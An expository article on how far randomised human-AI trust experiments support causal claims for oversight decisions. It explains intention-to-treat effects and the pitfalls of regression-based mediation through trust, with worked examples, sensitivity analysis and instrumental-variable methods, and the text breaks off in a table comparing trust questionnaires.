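# How much causal inference human-AI trust experiments can support for safety decisions

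## Trust, reliance and the experiments that study them

In human-AI trust experiments, people make decisions with advice from an AI system while researchers vary the advice, the interface or the instructions. Participants might judge whether a student will drop out of university, whether a diagnosis fits a patient, or which answer to a physics puzzle is right. Researchers then look at what participants did with the advice and what they said they thought of the system. The field grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where operators sometimes relied on failing machines and sometimes refused to use good ones.

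The experiments bear on safety because a person is often the last check on what an AI system produces, a role usually called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law indicate that they should. People across an organisation often share this work. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct a single AI-written report while a developer watches for a slow decline in the system's accuracy.

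Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer who doubts the system but approves its faulty output anyway has not prevented any harm. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and performing better together than either the person or the AI could alone. Most experiments discussed here concern error detection.

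Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others. Anyone who has to meet such a requirement will want to know which oversight interventions work. An oversight intervention is a change to interface, procedure or training that is meant to help people catch AI errors.

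### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the machine's output, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Lee and See placed the two in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may rely on it mainly because they doubt their own skill.

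Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from participants' decisions. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matches the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes their answer to the AI's. Neither measure shows whether the advice was correct, so studies concerned with safety also count overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output). Under this definition, a person who accepts a wrong answer is overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers prefer a narrower measure that counts only people who first answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, but it requires participants to answer before they see the advice.

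*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should and not otherwise. The experiments had about 309 participants on average, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Seven studies found that their interventions helped, five found that they did harm, and six found no clear effect.

Not every paper distinguishes trust from reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses "trust" to mean following advice. Its main result is that participants who never learned the right answers were still persuaded by a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time. This measures reliance rather than an attitude, though the experiments also collected ratings of the assistant.

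*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) shows how far trust as an attitude can diverge from reliance as a behaviour. In the study, 298 people saw the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An apparent AI system also offered a prediction for each student, and four of its 15 predictions were wrong. Half the participants saw the prediction straight away. The other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it, a workflow that some designers favour because it should make people think before they defer. Some participants in each half also saw an explanation of the prediction. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire after the last case.

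Trust and agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25, which means they shared about 6% of their variance (0.25 squared). Some of the weakness may be noise, since 15 decisions give only a rough measure of a person's habits. Spillner and colleagues also point out that participants whose own judgment happens to match the AI's will often agree with it, whatever they think of it.

The effects of the workflow are more informative than the correlation. Answering first had no significant overall effect on reported trust, but it multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Among participants who saw no explanations, the answer-first group had higher overreliance, while its average trust was if anything slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). An evaluator who used only the questionnaire would have missed the harm. The setting was artificial, with lay participants,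 imagined stakes and scripted predictions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real student offices. Still, one such case is enough to show that reliance can change without a matching change in trust.

Professionals show a similar gap between trust and reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health workers, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations for fictional patients. They trusted the incorrect recommendations about three quarters of a point less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they used a system they thought was bad at mathematics because they had nothing else to turn to late at night.

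### An approval prompt and 400 reviewers

Consider an invented experiment. Four hundred reviewers judge recommendations from an AI system, some of them faulty, and may approve or reject each one. A random half of the reviewers see a prompt before they can approve. The prompt has two parts, a 20-second wait and a sentence stating the AI's error rate. All the reviewers also rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Take the results as exact, with sampling error set aside:

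| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations accepted | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 90% | 82% | −8 points |
| Mean trust (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Both parts of the prompt resemble interventions that researchers have recommended or tested. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends "friction mechanisms", such as an extra click or a disclaimer, to slow people down at critical decisions. The sentence about errors resembles messages that Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested on 500 people considering chatbots for health information (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026). Compared with a generic disclaimer, a set of cards describing the risks lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and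 the study did not observe whether people accepted or rejected actual advice. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a test of three interventions, including a permanent disclaimer, on 400 people. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but participants generally got no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

### What random assignment gives

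One reviewer facing one faulty recommendation has two possible results, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the reviewer would do with the prompt, and Y(0) is what the same reviewer would do without it, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The effect of the prompt on this reviewer is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the reviewer either sees the prompt or does not.

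The average over all reviewers is within reach, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The group with the prompt supplies an estimate of the first average on the right, and the group without it supplies an estimate of the second. This works only if each group fairly represents all 400 reviewers, which is why they are assigned at random. Careful reviewers, tired reviewers and AI enthusiasts then all have the same chance of being in either group. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) explains that randomisation tends to balance both observed and unobserved characteristics. Chance can still leave the groups somewhat uneven, and confidence intervals allow for this. If the reviewers had chosen for themselves whether to switch the prompt on, the careful ones might have chosen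 it more often, and a difference of 15 points could have reflected their care rather than any effect of the prompt.

The result is the total effect, the average difference in outcome between the groups as randomly assigned, with nobody dropped. Medical researchers call it the intention-to-treat effect. Here it is −15 percentage points for faulty recommendations and −8 for correct ones. It includes reviewers who looked away during the wait or never read the sentence. That suits a company deciding whether to introduce the prompt, since some of its staff will look away too. Many researchers instead drop participants who fail a later question about whether they noticed the treatment, which can destroy the balance that random assignment created.

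A total effect is an average, so different patterns of individual effects can produce the same total. The prompt might stop 15% of reviewers from accepting a given faulty recommendation and change nothing for the rest. Or it might stop 25% and lead another 10% to accept one they would otherwise have rejected, for example because a stated error rate of 3% reassured them. The table is consistent with both patterns, and with any share of helped reviewers from 15% to 55%, as long as the share of harmed reviewers is 15 points smaller. An exercise in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) asks students to show that a treatment can have an average benefit without benefiting most people.

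### Whether the prompt works, and how

Acceptance of faulty recommendations and trust both fell. The prompt may have reduced acceptance by lowering trust, but the two declines alone do not establish this. Under this explanation, reviewers learn the error rate, trust the system less, and approve fewer of its recommendations. Trust would then be a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The part of the total effect that operates through trust is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. If the prompt worked only by lowering trust, the indirect effect would be −15 points and the direct effect would be zero.

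But other explanations fit the same table. The wait might give reviewers time to check each recommendation and find more faults. If they fill in the questionnaire afterwards, those faults could lead them to report less trust, so the fall in trust would result from the better checking. Or the wait might simply annoy reviewers. It comes only before approving, so a reviewer in a hurry has a reason to reject, and an irritated reviewer may rate the system lower on every question, including the ones about trust. This last explanation would also account for the fall in acceptance of correct recommendations.

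Random assignment does not distinguish between them. It shows that the prompt caused trust to fall by half a point and acceptance of faulty recommendations to fall by 15 points. It does not show whether trust affected acceptance, because nobody assigned reviewers their level of trust. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, describe this as the standard difficulty in explaining why a treatment works, since the mediator (here, trust) usually isn't randomized even when the treatment is.

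Kwon and Roth illustrate it with an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where researchers told a random group of men how many other men approved of women working outside the home. More of these men signed their wives up for a job-search service, and more of their wives applied for jobs over the following months. Sign-up was not random, so comparing families who did and did not sign up would also compare families with different attitudes to work. Kwon and Roth instead asked the narrower question of whether the service could account for all the extra applications, and found that it could not. They estimate that the information led at least 11% of the women whose husbands would never have signed them up to apply for jobs.

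Human-AI studies more often try to split the effect into parts by regressing the outcome on both the treatment and the measured attitude. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) warned that the usual statistical methods for identifying mechanisms rest on assumptions that no data can test, and that the resulting estimates can be biased even when the experiment was flawless.

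If a company keeps the prompt exactly as tested, with the same reviewers and the same AI system, the prompt's total effect may be all it needs to know. If something changes, it also needs to know why the prompt works. For example, managers might decide that the wait takes too long and keep only the sentence. They lose nothing if the prompt works by lowering trust and the sentence is what lowers it, but if reviewers were using the 20 seconds to check, they remove the protection and keep only the warning. If managers move the prompt to a more accurate system, the sentence will state a smaller error rate, which might raise trust, while the wait will still give reviewers the same time to check. Managers might also rely on the prompt as a safeguard and let the AI system handle riskier cases because a person approves each one. But a 20-second check won't catch a fault that takes ten minutes to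 find, and lowered trust may recover after a month of good recommendations.

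## Why regression-based mediation can mislead in a randomised experiment

The usual way to find out whether the approval prompt works by lowering trust is to run three regressions on the experiment's data. The method comes from a 1986 article by the psychologists Baron and Kenny, which had more than 17,000 citations by 2010. That year, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto worked out when the method gives the correct answer, in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Bullock and Green write in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021) that nearly every issue of the leading journals of social and personality psychology contains such an analysis, and that researchers have largely ignored decades of criticism of the method from statisticians.

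### Three equations and a product

Let T be 1 for a reviewer who sees the prompt and 0 for one who does not. Let M be the reviewer's trust rating, and let Y be the percentage of faulty recommendations that the reviewer accepts. The three equations are:

M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + cT + e₂

Y = i₃ + c′T + bM + e₃

The i terms are constants, and the e terms are errors, which contain everything else that makes one reviewer differ from another. In the first equation, a is the effect of the prompt on trust, which was −0.5 in the reviewer experiment. In the second, c is the total effect of the prompt on acceptance, which was −15 points. In the third, which includes both the prompt and trust, b is the difference in acceptance that goes with one extra point of trust among reviewers in the same group, and c′ is what remains of the prompt's effect once trust is in the equation.

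The analyst multiplies a by b and reports the product as the indirect effect. If the prompt lowers trust by half a point (a = −0.5), and each point of trust goes with 10 more points of acceptance (b = 10), the product is −5 points. In linear regressions on the same reviewers, c always equals c′ + ab, so the product is also the difference between the prompt's coefficient without trust in the regression (c) and with it (c′).

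Baron and Kenny required a, b and c all to differ from zero to establish mediation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that the condition on c is unnecessary, because direct and indirect effects of opposite signs can cancel out. Some researchers report "full mediation" when c′ is not statistically significant, but in a small sample even a large c′ may not be significant.

Random assignment protects a and c from confounding, because chance alone decided who saw the prompt, but it does not protect b. Estimating b means comparing reviewers in the same group who trust the system to different degrees, and those reviewers may also differ in many other ways, as they would in a survey without random assignment.

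### Where the bias comes from

Some people tend to defer to machines. They report more trust in an AI system and accept more of its recommendations, and they might do both even if trust had no effect on what they accept. This tendency is a mediator-outcome confounder, a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. It is part of both e₁ and e₃, so the two errors are correlated.

To see what this does to the estimates, let b and c′ stand for the true causal effects, and write b̂ and ĉ′ for what the regression gives in a very large sample. When the third equation includes T, the regression estimates b from the part of trust that T does not explain, which is e₁:

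b̂ = cov(Y, e₁) / var(e₁)

Now replace Y with the right-hand side of the third equation, and replace M there with the right-hand side of the first. The terms in T drop out, because random assignment makes T uncorrelated with e₁. That leaves:

b̂ = b + cov(e₁, e₃) / var(e₁)

The total effect is still correct, and the direct and indirect estimates have to add up to it. Any error in b̂ therefore produces an opposite error in the direct effect:

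ĉ′ = c − ab̂ = c′ − a × cov(e₁, e₃) / var(e₁)

The prompt's coefficient in the third equation is therefore wrong, even though the prompt was randomly assigned. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with a bet on which of two calculus students, Siri or Alexa, will get the better grade. Alexa's class was randomly assigned weekly quizzes, and Siri's was not. Quizzes make students study more, so the sensible bet is Alexa. Suppose the bettor then learns that students who love mathematics study longer, and that Siri and Alexa both studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that long without quizzes, so she probably loves mathematics more, and the bet should move to her. Among students who study equal hours, having had quizzes predicts a lower grade, even though quizzes raise grades.

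A regression that holds study hours constant makes the same comparison. In Simonsohn's example, an extra hour of study raises a grade by 1%, but the regression estimates 2% because keen students both study more and do other things that raise their grades. If the quizzes lead a student to study five extra hours, the regression predicts a 10% gain from those hours when the actual gain is 5%. The regression can reduce such errors only by lowering the coefficient on quizzes.

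### A case in which trust has no effect

Suppose that the following equations describe the 400 reviewers:

Trust = 5 − 0.5T + U

Acceptance = 60 − 15T + 10U + W

U is an unmeasured tendency to defer to machines, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. W is independent noise with a standard deviation of 17.3. The equations give the same averages as the experiment, though they would also put a few reviewers above 100%, which doesn't affect the argument. Trust does not appear in the second equation, so changing a reviewer's trust would not change what the reviewer accepts. The true indirect effect is therefore zero, and the true direct effect is −15 points.

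An analyst who cannot see U regresses acceptance on the prompt and on trust. Rearranging the first equation gives U = Trust − 5 + 0.5T, and putting that into the second gives:

Acceptance = 10 − 10T + 10 × Trust + W

The regression estimates b = 10, an indirect effect of −0.5 × 10 = −5 points and a direct effect of −10 points. A third of the prompt's effect therefore appears to go through trust, although none of it does.

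Suppose two reviewers both rate their trust at 5, one with the prompt and one without. The prompt lowered the first reviewer's trust by half a point, so this reviewer must have started out more deferential, with a U of 0.5 against 0 for the other. That extra deference adds 5 points of acceptance, so at equal trust the prompt seems to lower acceptance by only 10 points.

The false indirect effect grows with the treatment's effect on the attitude. If the prompt lowered trust by 1.5 points and everything else stayed the same, the estimated indirect effect through trust would be all 15 points. Simonsohn simulated a case in which the mediator had no effect on the outcome, but the regression estimate had it explaining 100% of the treatment's effect. An intervention that greatly changes how people rate an AI system is therefore especially likely to appear to work by changing their opinion of it.

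### Why larger samples and better software do not help

Researchers usually bootstrap a confidence interval for ab. They resample their own participants with replacement, recompute the product, and repeat this a thousand times or more. With 400 reviewers, the interval for the indirect effect would run from about −7 to −3 points and exclude zero, and with 40,000 it would narrow to about −5.2 to −4.8. Every new sample is drawn from the same reviewers, with the same unmeasured tendency to defer, so the bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies by chance but not how far it is from the truth.

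Structural equation software fits the equations together instead of one at a time. It can handle several mediators and allow for noisy questionnaires, but its standard form assumes that e₁ and e₃ are uncorrelated, which is what is in doubt. A good fit doesn't support that assumption, because the model has three coefficients (a, b and c′) to match the three covariances among the prompt, trust and acceptance, so it always fits perfectly. If the analyst lets the errors correlate, the three covariances can't determine the four unknowns. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto prove that, without a further assumption about the mediator, data of this kind are compatible with any error correlation between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size.

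More flexible estimators have the same problem. *MediPFN* (2026), which introduces a neural-network method for mediation analysis, warns that an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome can bias the estimated indirect effect even when treatment is randomised.

Running the mediation analysis in both directions and keeping the version with the larger indirect effect does not help either. An analyst could treat acceptance as the mediator and trust as the outcome, reasoning that people who reject a system's advice come to think less of it. For the same 400 reviewers, this reversed analysis would attribute about 75% of the fall in trust to the fall in acceptance, whereas the original analysis attributed a third of the fall in acceptance to trust. Both models fit the data perfectly, even though neither variable affects the other in the equations that produced the data.

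### Why the error usually favours mediation

The estimated indirect effect is off by a × cov(e₁, e₃) / var(e₁). When the prompt lowers both trust and acceptance, a is negative. Anything that raises both trust and acceptance, such as a liking for technology or a reluctance to argue with official-looking output, then makes the indirect effect look larger than it is.

Simonsohn argues that this is normal. Researchers run a mediation analysis because they expect the treatment to move both the mediator and the outcome, and if one cause can do that, others probably can too. He concludes that the problem affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses. His conclusion is a judgement of plausibility rather than a count, but it is hard to reject for an attitude like trust, which reflects so much about a person.

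The error can also go in the opposite direction and hide a real indirect effect. Experienced reviewers might trust a system more because they know it well, and accept fewer faulty recommendations because they know the subject. Experience would then make cov(e₁, e₃) negative. Random error in the trust ratings can also hide an indirect effect, because it pulls b̂ towards zero. So failing to find mediation through trust is not strong evidence that trust plays no part.

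### The indirect effect in potential outcomes

The equations define the indirect effect as a product of coefficients, which makes sense only if the equations are right. Potential outcomes give a definition that does not depend on any regression. Let M(1) be the trust a reviewer would have with the prompt and M(0) the trust the same reviewer would have without it. Let Y(t, m) be what the reviewer would do with the prompt on (t = 1) or off (t = 0) and trust at level m. Then:

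indirect effect = average of [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

direct effect = average of [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when every reviewer sees the prompt and only trust changes, from what it would be without the prompt to what it would be with it. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when trust stays at what it would be without the prompt and only the prompt changes. When the two effects are added, Y(1, M(0)) cancels, leaving the total effect.

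That term describes a reviewer who sees the prompt but keeps the level of trust they would have had without it. No reviewer in the experiment fits this description, and neither group can substitute for one who does. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) treats this as the reason mechanisms are harder to identify than effects.

A second indirect effect, the average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is defined with the prompt off. The two indirect effects differ if trust affects Y more when the prompt is on the screen. The three equations assume they are equal. Analysts can relax this assumption by adding the product of T and M to the third equation, but this does not remove confounding.

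### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto give an assumption under which the data do reveal the indirect effect. They call it sequential ignorability, and it has two parts. First, given background variables X measured before treatment, the treatment is independent of all the potential outcomes and potential mediator values. Second, among people with the same treatment and the same X, the mediator is independent of the potential outcomes:

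Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) given T = t and X = x, for every combination of t, t′, m and x

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption also requires that every level of the mediator be possible in each treatment group at each value of X. If both parts hold and the equations are linear with no interaction, ab is the average indirect effect. Baron and Kenny's arithmetic is therefore sound, but the result can mislead if the assumption is false.

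A randomised experiment guarantees the first part. The second is that trust is as good as random among reviewers who share the same group and the same measured background. For example, among reviewers who saw the prompt and have equal experience, some might rate their trust at 3 and others at 6. For the second part to hold, both sets of reviewers would have to accept faulty recommendations at the same average rate if everyone's trust were set to 4. Economists call this kind of condition selection on observables, as does *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026). In *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, Ohnishi and Li (2026) write that the condition is "rarely supported by design" in a randomised trial.

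A medical trial shows how easily regression-based mediation fails. The PROSPECT study gave some elderly patients with depression a specialist who worked with them and their doctors. Depression fell, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the fall came from greater use of antidepressants. Small (2018) points out in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* that patients who developed other illnesses during the study may have avoided antidepressants because they were already taking so many drugs, and may also have become more depressed. Comparing patients who did and did not take antidepressants would then mix the effect of the drugs with the effect of the illnesses.

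The assumption causes particular trouble when the treatment changes the confounder. If the 20-second wait leads reviewers to check more carefully, and checking affects both trust and acceptance, a regression that omits checking will attribute some of its effect on acceptance to trust. Adding each reviewer's checking time to the regression would not solve the problem. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto note that their result does not allow for confounders of this kind, even when researchers have measured them. A result by the epidemiologist James Robins does, but only if the prompt's direct effect on each reviewer is the same at every level of trust.

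Simonsohn also makes a related objection, which he considers more familiar than the one about random assignment. A treatment usually changes several things at once, and a measured mediator will pick up the effects of other mediators that researchers left out. This objection applies to the approval prompt, which might change trust, checking and irritation together.

### What random assignment can show without the assumption

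Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto examined which indirect effects remain possible without the assumption in experiments where the mediator and the outcome each have only two values and researchers randomise only the treatment. They derived the narrowest range certain to contain the true indirect effect in a very large sample. The range always includes zero, so such an experiment alone can never show whether an indirect effect is positive or negative.

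The reviewer experiment can serve as an illustration if trust is simply high or low and each reviewer judges one faulty recommendation. Suppose the results per 100 reviewers in each group are:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust, accepts | 50 | 33 |
| High trust, rejects | 20 | 17 |
| Low trust, accepts | 10 | 12 |
| Low trust, rejects | 20 | 38 |

Acceptance falls from 60% to 45%, as before, and reviewers with high trust accept far more often than those with low trust. The formulas give a range for the indirect effect of −55 to +42 percentage points when the prompt is on, and −60 to +40 when it is off.

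No table of this kind can rule out an effect of zero. Exactly the same table could come from a population in which trust changes nobody's decision and the people who would accept anyway are also the people who report high trust.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also give an example based on an experiment about immigration news. People who read a negative story with a picture of a Latino man reported more anxiety than other readers, and 82% of them wanted less immigration, compared with 64% of the others. The question was whether anxiety explained the difference. In a population simulated to match those results, the true indirect effect with the treatment on was 30 points, and the range was −17.5 to 82.5.

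Kwon and Roth address a narrower question without assuming that the mediator is as good as random. They ask only whether the whole effect goes through the mediator, as they did for the Saudi job-search service. In the simplest version, they assume instead that the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction. Here, that would mean the prompt lowers some reviewers' trust and raises nobody's.

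Under that assumption, the 50 reviewers who have high trust with the prompt would also have had it without the prompt. If the prompt works only through trust, it cannot have changed their decisions, so 33 of them would accept and 17 would reject in either case. This is possible because the high-trust reviewers in the group without the prompt include 50 who accept and 20 who reject. The counts for low-trust reviewers are also consistent with the prompt working only through trust. So these results are compatible both with the prompt working entirely through trust and with trust having no effect.

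If 25 of the 50 high-trust reviewers with the prompt had instead rejected the recommendation, compared with only 20 high-trust reviewers in the other group, at least 5 in every 100 reviewers would have changed their decision while their trust stayed high. The prompt must then have affected decisions through something other than whether trust was high or low. The test can therefore reject the claim that trust explains the prompt's whole effect, but passing it does not show that trust explains any of the effect. The assumption about direction may also fail, since a low stated error rate could reassure some reviewers. Kwon and Roth let analysts allow for a limited share of such people, or drop the assumption altogether.

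### Measuring background variables

To defend a stronger claim about trust, researchers can start by measuring likely confounders before the experiment and adding them to the regressions. For the approval prompt, these might include general attitudes to automation, experience with the task, and how often each reviewer accepted faulty recommendations in a practice round. The claim then depends on the assumption that no other important factor affects both trust and acceptance.

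Controlling for reviewers' tendency to defer removes all of the bias only if that tendency is measured perfectly. Suppose reviewers' trust also varies for reasons unrelated to acceptance, such as mood, which adds an independent term with a standard deviation of 1 to the trust equation. Without any controls, the regression now gives a false indirect effect of −2.5 points. Controlling for a questionnaire measure of the tendency to defer shrinks this to −1.7 if the measure's noise variance equals its signal variance, and to −0.8 if the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance.

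In the original equations, the tendency to defer accounts for all the differences in trust within a treatment group, so even an analyst who measured it well and controlled for it would have no variation in trust left to study. This violates positivity, the requirement that every relevant level of the mediator could occur in each treatment group at each value of the background variables. In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) find that researchers seldom check positivity, and they provide software for checking it.

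They tried the software on a survey of 6,224 university students, with religious involvement as the mediator between childhood violence and violence in dating relationships. For an analysis that set everyone's religious involvement to its highest level, they found 14 subgroups in which that level was too rare to support a comparison, 13 of them among students who had experienced violence as children. A trust experiment would have a similar gap if hardly any experienced reviewers who saw the prompt reported high trust. Different definitions of direct and indirect effects require different versions of the check.

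### Sensitivity analysis

Since no one can measure every confounder, analysts can ask how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to overturn the result. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto do this with a single number, ρ (rho), the correlation between e₁ and e₃. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. For any other value, the indirect effect in the linear model is:

(a × s₂ / s₁) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

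Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between e₁ and e₂, which is simply the correlation between trust and acceptance within the groups. The data supply everything except ρ. For the 400 reviewers, s₁ is 1, s₂ is 20 and r is 0.5, which gives:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| 0 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
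| 0.25 | −2.8 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −15.0 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | −18.5 |

The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, which is 0.5 here. At that point, confounders account for the whole correlation between trust and acceptance within the groups. ρ² equals the share of leftover variance in trust that the confounder explains, multiplied by the share it explains in acceptance. To produce a correlation of 0.5, a confounder would therefore have to explain, for example, half of the leftover variance in each.

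The true correlation in the example is exactly 0.5, because the tendency to defer explains all the leftover variance in trust and a quarter of it in acceptance. An analyst who thought that standard sounded demanding might wrongly call the result robust. Many real results would be more fragile. In the study of student records by Spillner and colleagues, trust and agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25. If the correlation within groups is that low, a confounder that explains a quarter of the leftover variance in each variable is enough to remove the indirect effect.

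Sensitivity analysis is more persuasive when researchers can name the likely confounders and say in which direction each would bias the estimate. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval included zero. Regression attributed 0.51 of those points to greater concern for public order. This indirect effect would keep its sign unless ρ was below −0.68. The most obvious confounder was political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so ideology would have led the regression to understate the indirect effect.

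Some applied researchers now report the analysis routinely. *The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams* (2026) tests whether that ability improves performance by increasing effort, measured by the number of messages a team sends. It reports bootstrap intervals from 1,000 resamples and uses standard software to find the value of ρ at which the indirect effect reaches zero. However, the ρ method covers only confounders that precede the treatment, so it would not account for the extra checking that the approval prompt might cause.

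Ohnishi and Li object to summarising confounding in a single number, because it may differ between treatment groups, levels of the mediator and kinds of people. Their method separates how much the confounder matters for the outcome from how unevenly it is spread across levels of the mediator. Suppose that reviewers' expected acceptance varies with an unmeasured tendency by a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that, within a treatment group, no type of reviewer is more than 1.25 times as common at a given trust score as in the group overall. The resulting distortion at that score is then at most 10 × √(1.25 − 1) = 5 points within that group. Researchers still have to justify both the 10 and the 1.25 from outside knowledge.

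*Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) applies a version of this method to a trial of chronic pain management, with the impact of pain on patients' lives as the mediator and disability as the outcome. It finds that plausible confounding between the mediator and the outcome could alter the split between the treatment's direct and indirect effects.

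### Baseline variables as instruments

A further approach allows for unmeasured confounders but needs people whose trust responds differently to the treatment. Suppose that half the 400 reviewers are new and half are experienced. The prompt lowers trust by one point among the new reviewers and has no effect on trust among the experienced ones, so the average fall is still half a point. Random assignment gives a valid total effect within each half. If trust affects acceptance, acceptance should fall by more among the new reviewers, and b follows from the comparison:

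b = (difference between the halves in the effect on acceptance) / (difference between the halves in the effect on trust)

If acceptance falls by 15 points in both halves, b is 0 / −1 = 0, the correct value in this example. Reviewers who tend to defer don't bias this estimate, because random assignment balances them between the prompt and no-prompt groups within each half. If acceptance instead fell by 20 points among new reviewers and 10 among experienced ones, b would be −10 / −1 = 10, the indirect effect would be −5 points, and the direct effect would be −10 points.

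Small describes the general two-stage method. The analyst first regresses the mediator on treatment, the baseline variable and their product, and uses the result to predict each person's mediator value. The analyst then regresses the outcome on treatment, the baseline variable and the predicted mediator. The product of treatment and the baseline variable is the instrument, a source of variation in the mediator that is unrelated to the unmeasured confounders.

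The method makes three assumptions. First, the baseline variable must change how much the treatment moves the mediator. Second, it must not change the average direct effect of the treatment or the average effect of the mediator on the outcome. Third, among people with the same treatment and baseline value, a person's level of the mediator must be unrelated to how strongly the mediator affects that person's outcome. The third assumption is weaker than sequential ignorability because it allows people with high trust to differ from others in how much they would accept regardless of their trust.

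For oversight experiments, the second assumption is the hardest to believe. Experienced reviewers can probably make better use of a 20-second wait. Suppose the wait alone lowers acceptance by 20 points among experienced reviewers and by 10 among new ones, and trust has no effect on acceptance. The formula then gives b = 10 / −1 = −10, which wrongly implies that trusting the system makes people accept less of its faulty output. Small provides a sensitivity analysis for failures of this assumption, but its results again depend on numbers that the analyst has to choose.

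The method also needs a lot of data. If the baseline variable barely changes the treatment's effect on the mediator, the estimate moves closer to the biased estimate from ordinary regression. The usual check is the first-stage F statistic for the instrument, which according to Small should exceed about 9 with one baseline variable and about 27 with fifteen. With 400 reviewers and a one-point difference between the halves, F would be about 25. With a half-point difference it would be about 6, which is too low. Even with the one-point difference, the 95% interval for b would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, compared with less than 2 for the biased ordinary regression.

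## Trust as the mediator in human-AI studies

Trust, like any mediator, can share unmeasured causes with the outcome. It is also hard to measure, because researchers have only people's own reports of it and different questionnaires define it differently. Researchers often ask about trust after participants have made the decisions that trust is supposed to explain.

Three experiments from 2026 show how these difficulties affect results. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should approve a flood-defence budget that experts had recommended. Participants decided, talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and decided again. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested how explanations of an AI's recommendations affect people judging car prices. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and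 Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, had 285 US adults rate financial advice written in different styles. Each team randomised something about the AI or its advice, then used regressions to link trust to reliance.

### What the questionnaires ask

All three teams used seven-point scales, but their questions differed:

| Study | Name of the measure | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Emotional trust | Whether people feel secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant |
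| Yazan and colleagues | Competent trust | Whether the assistant is honest, has integrity and gives unbiased information |
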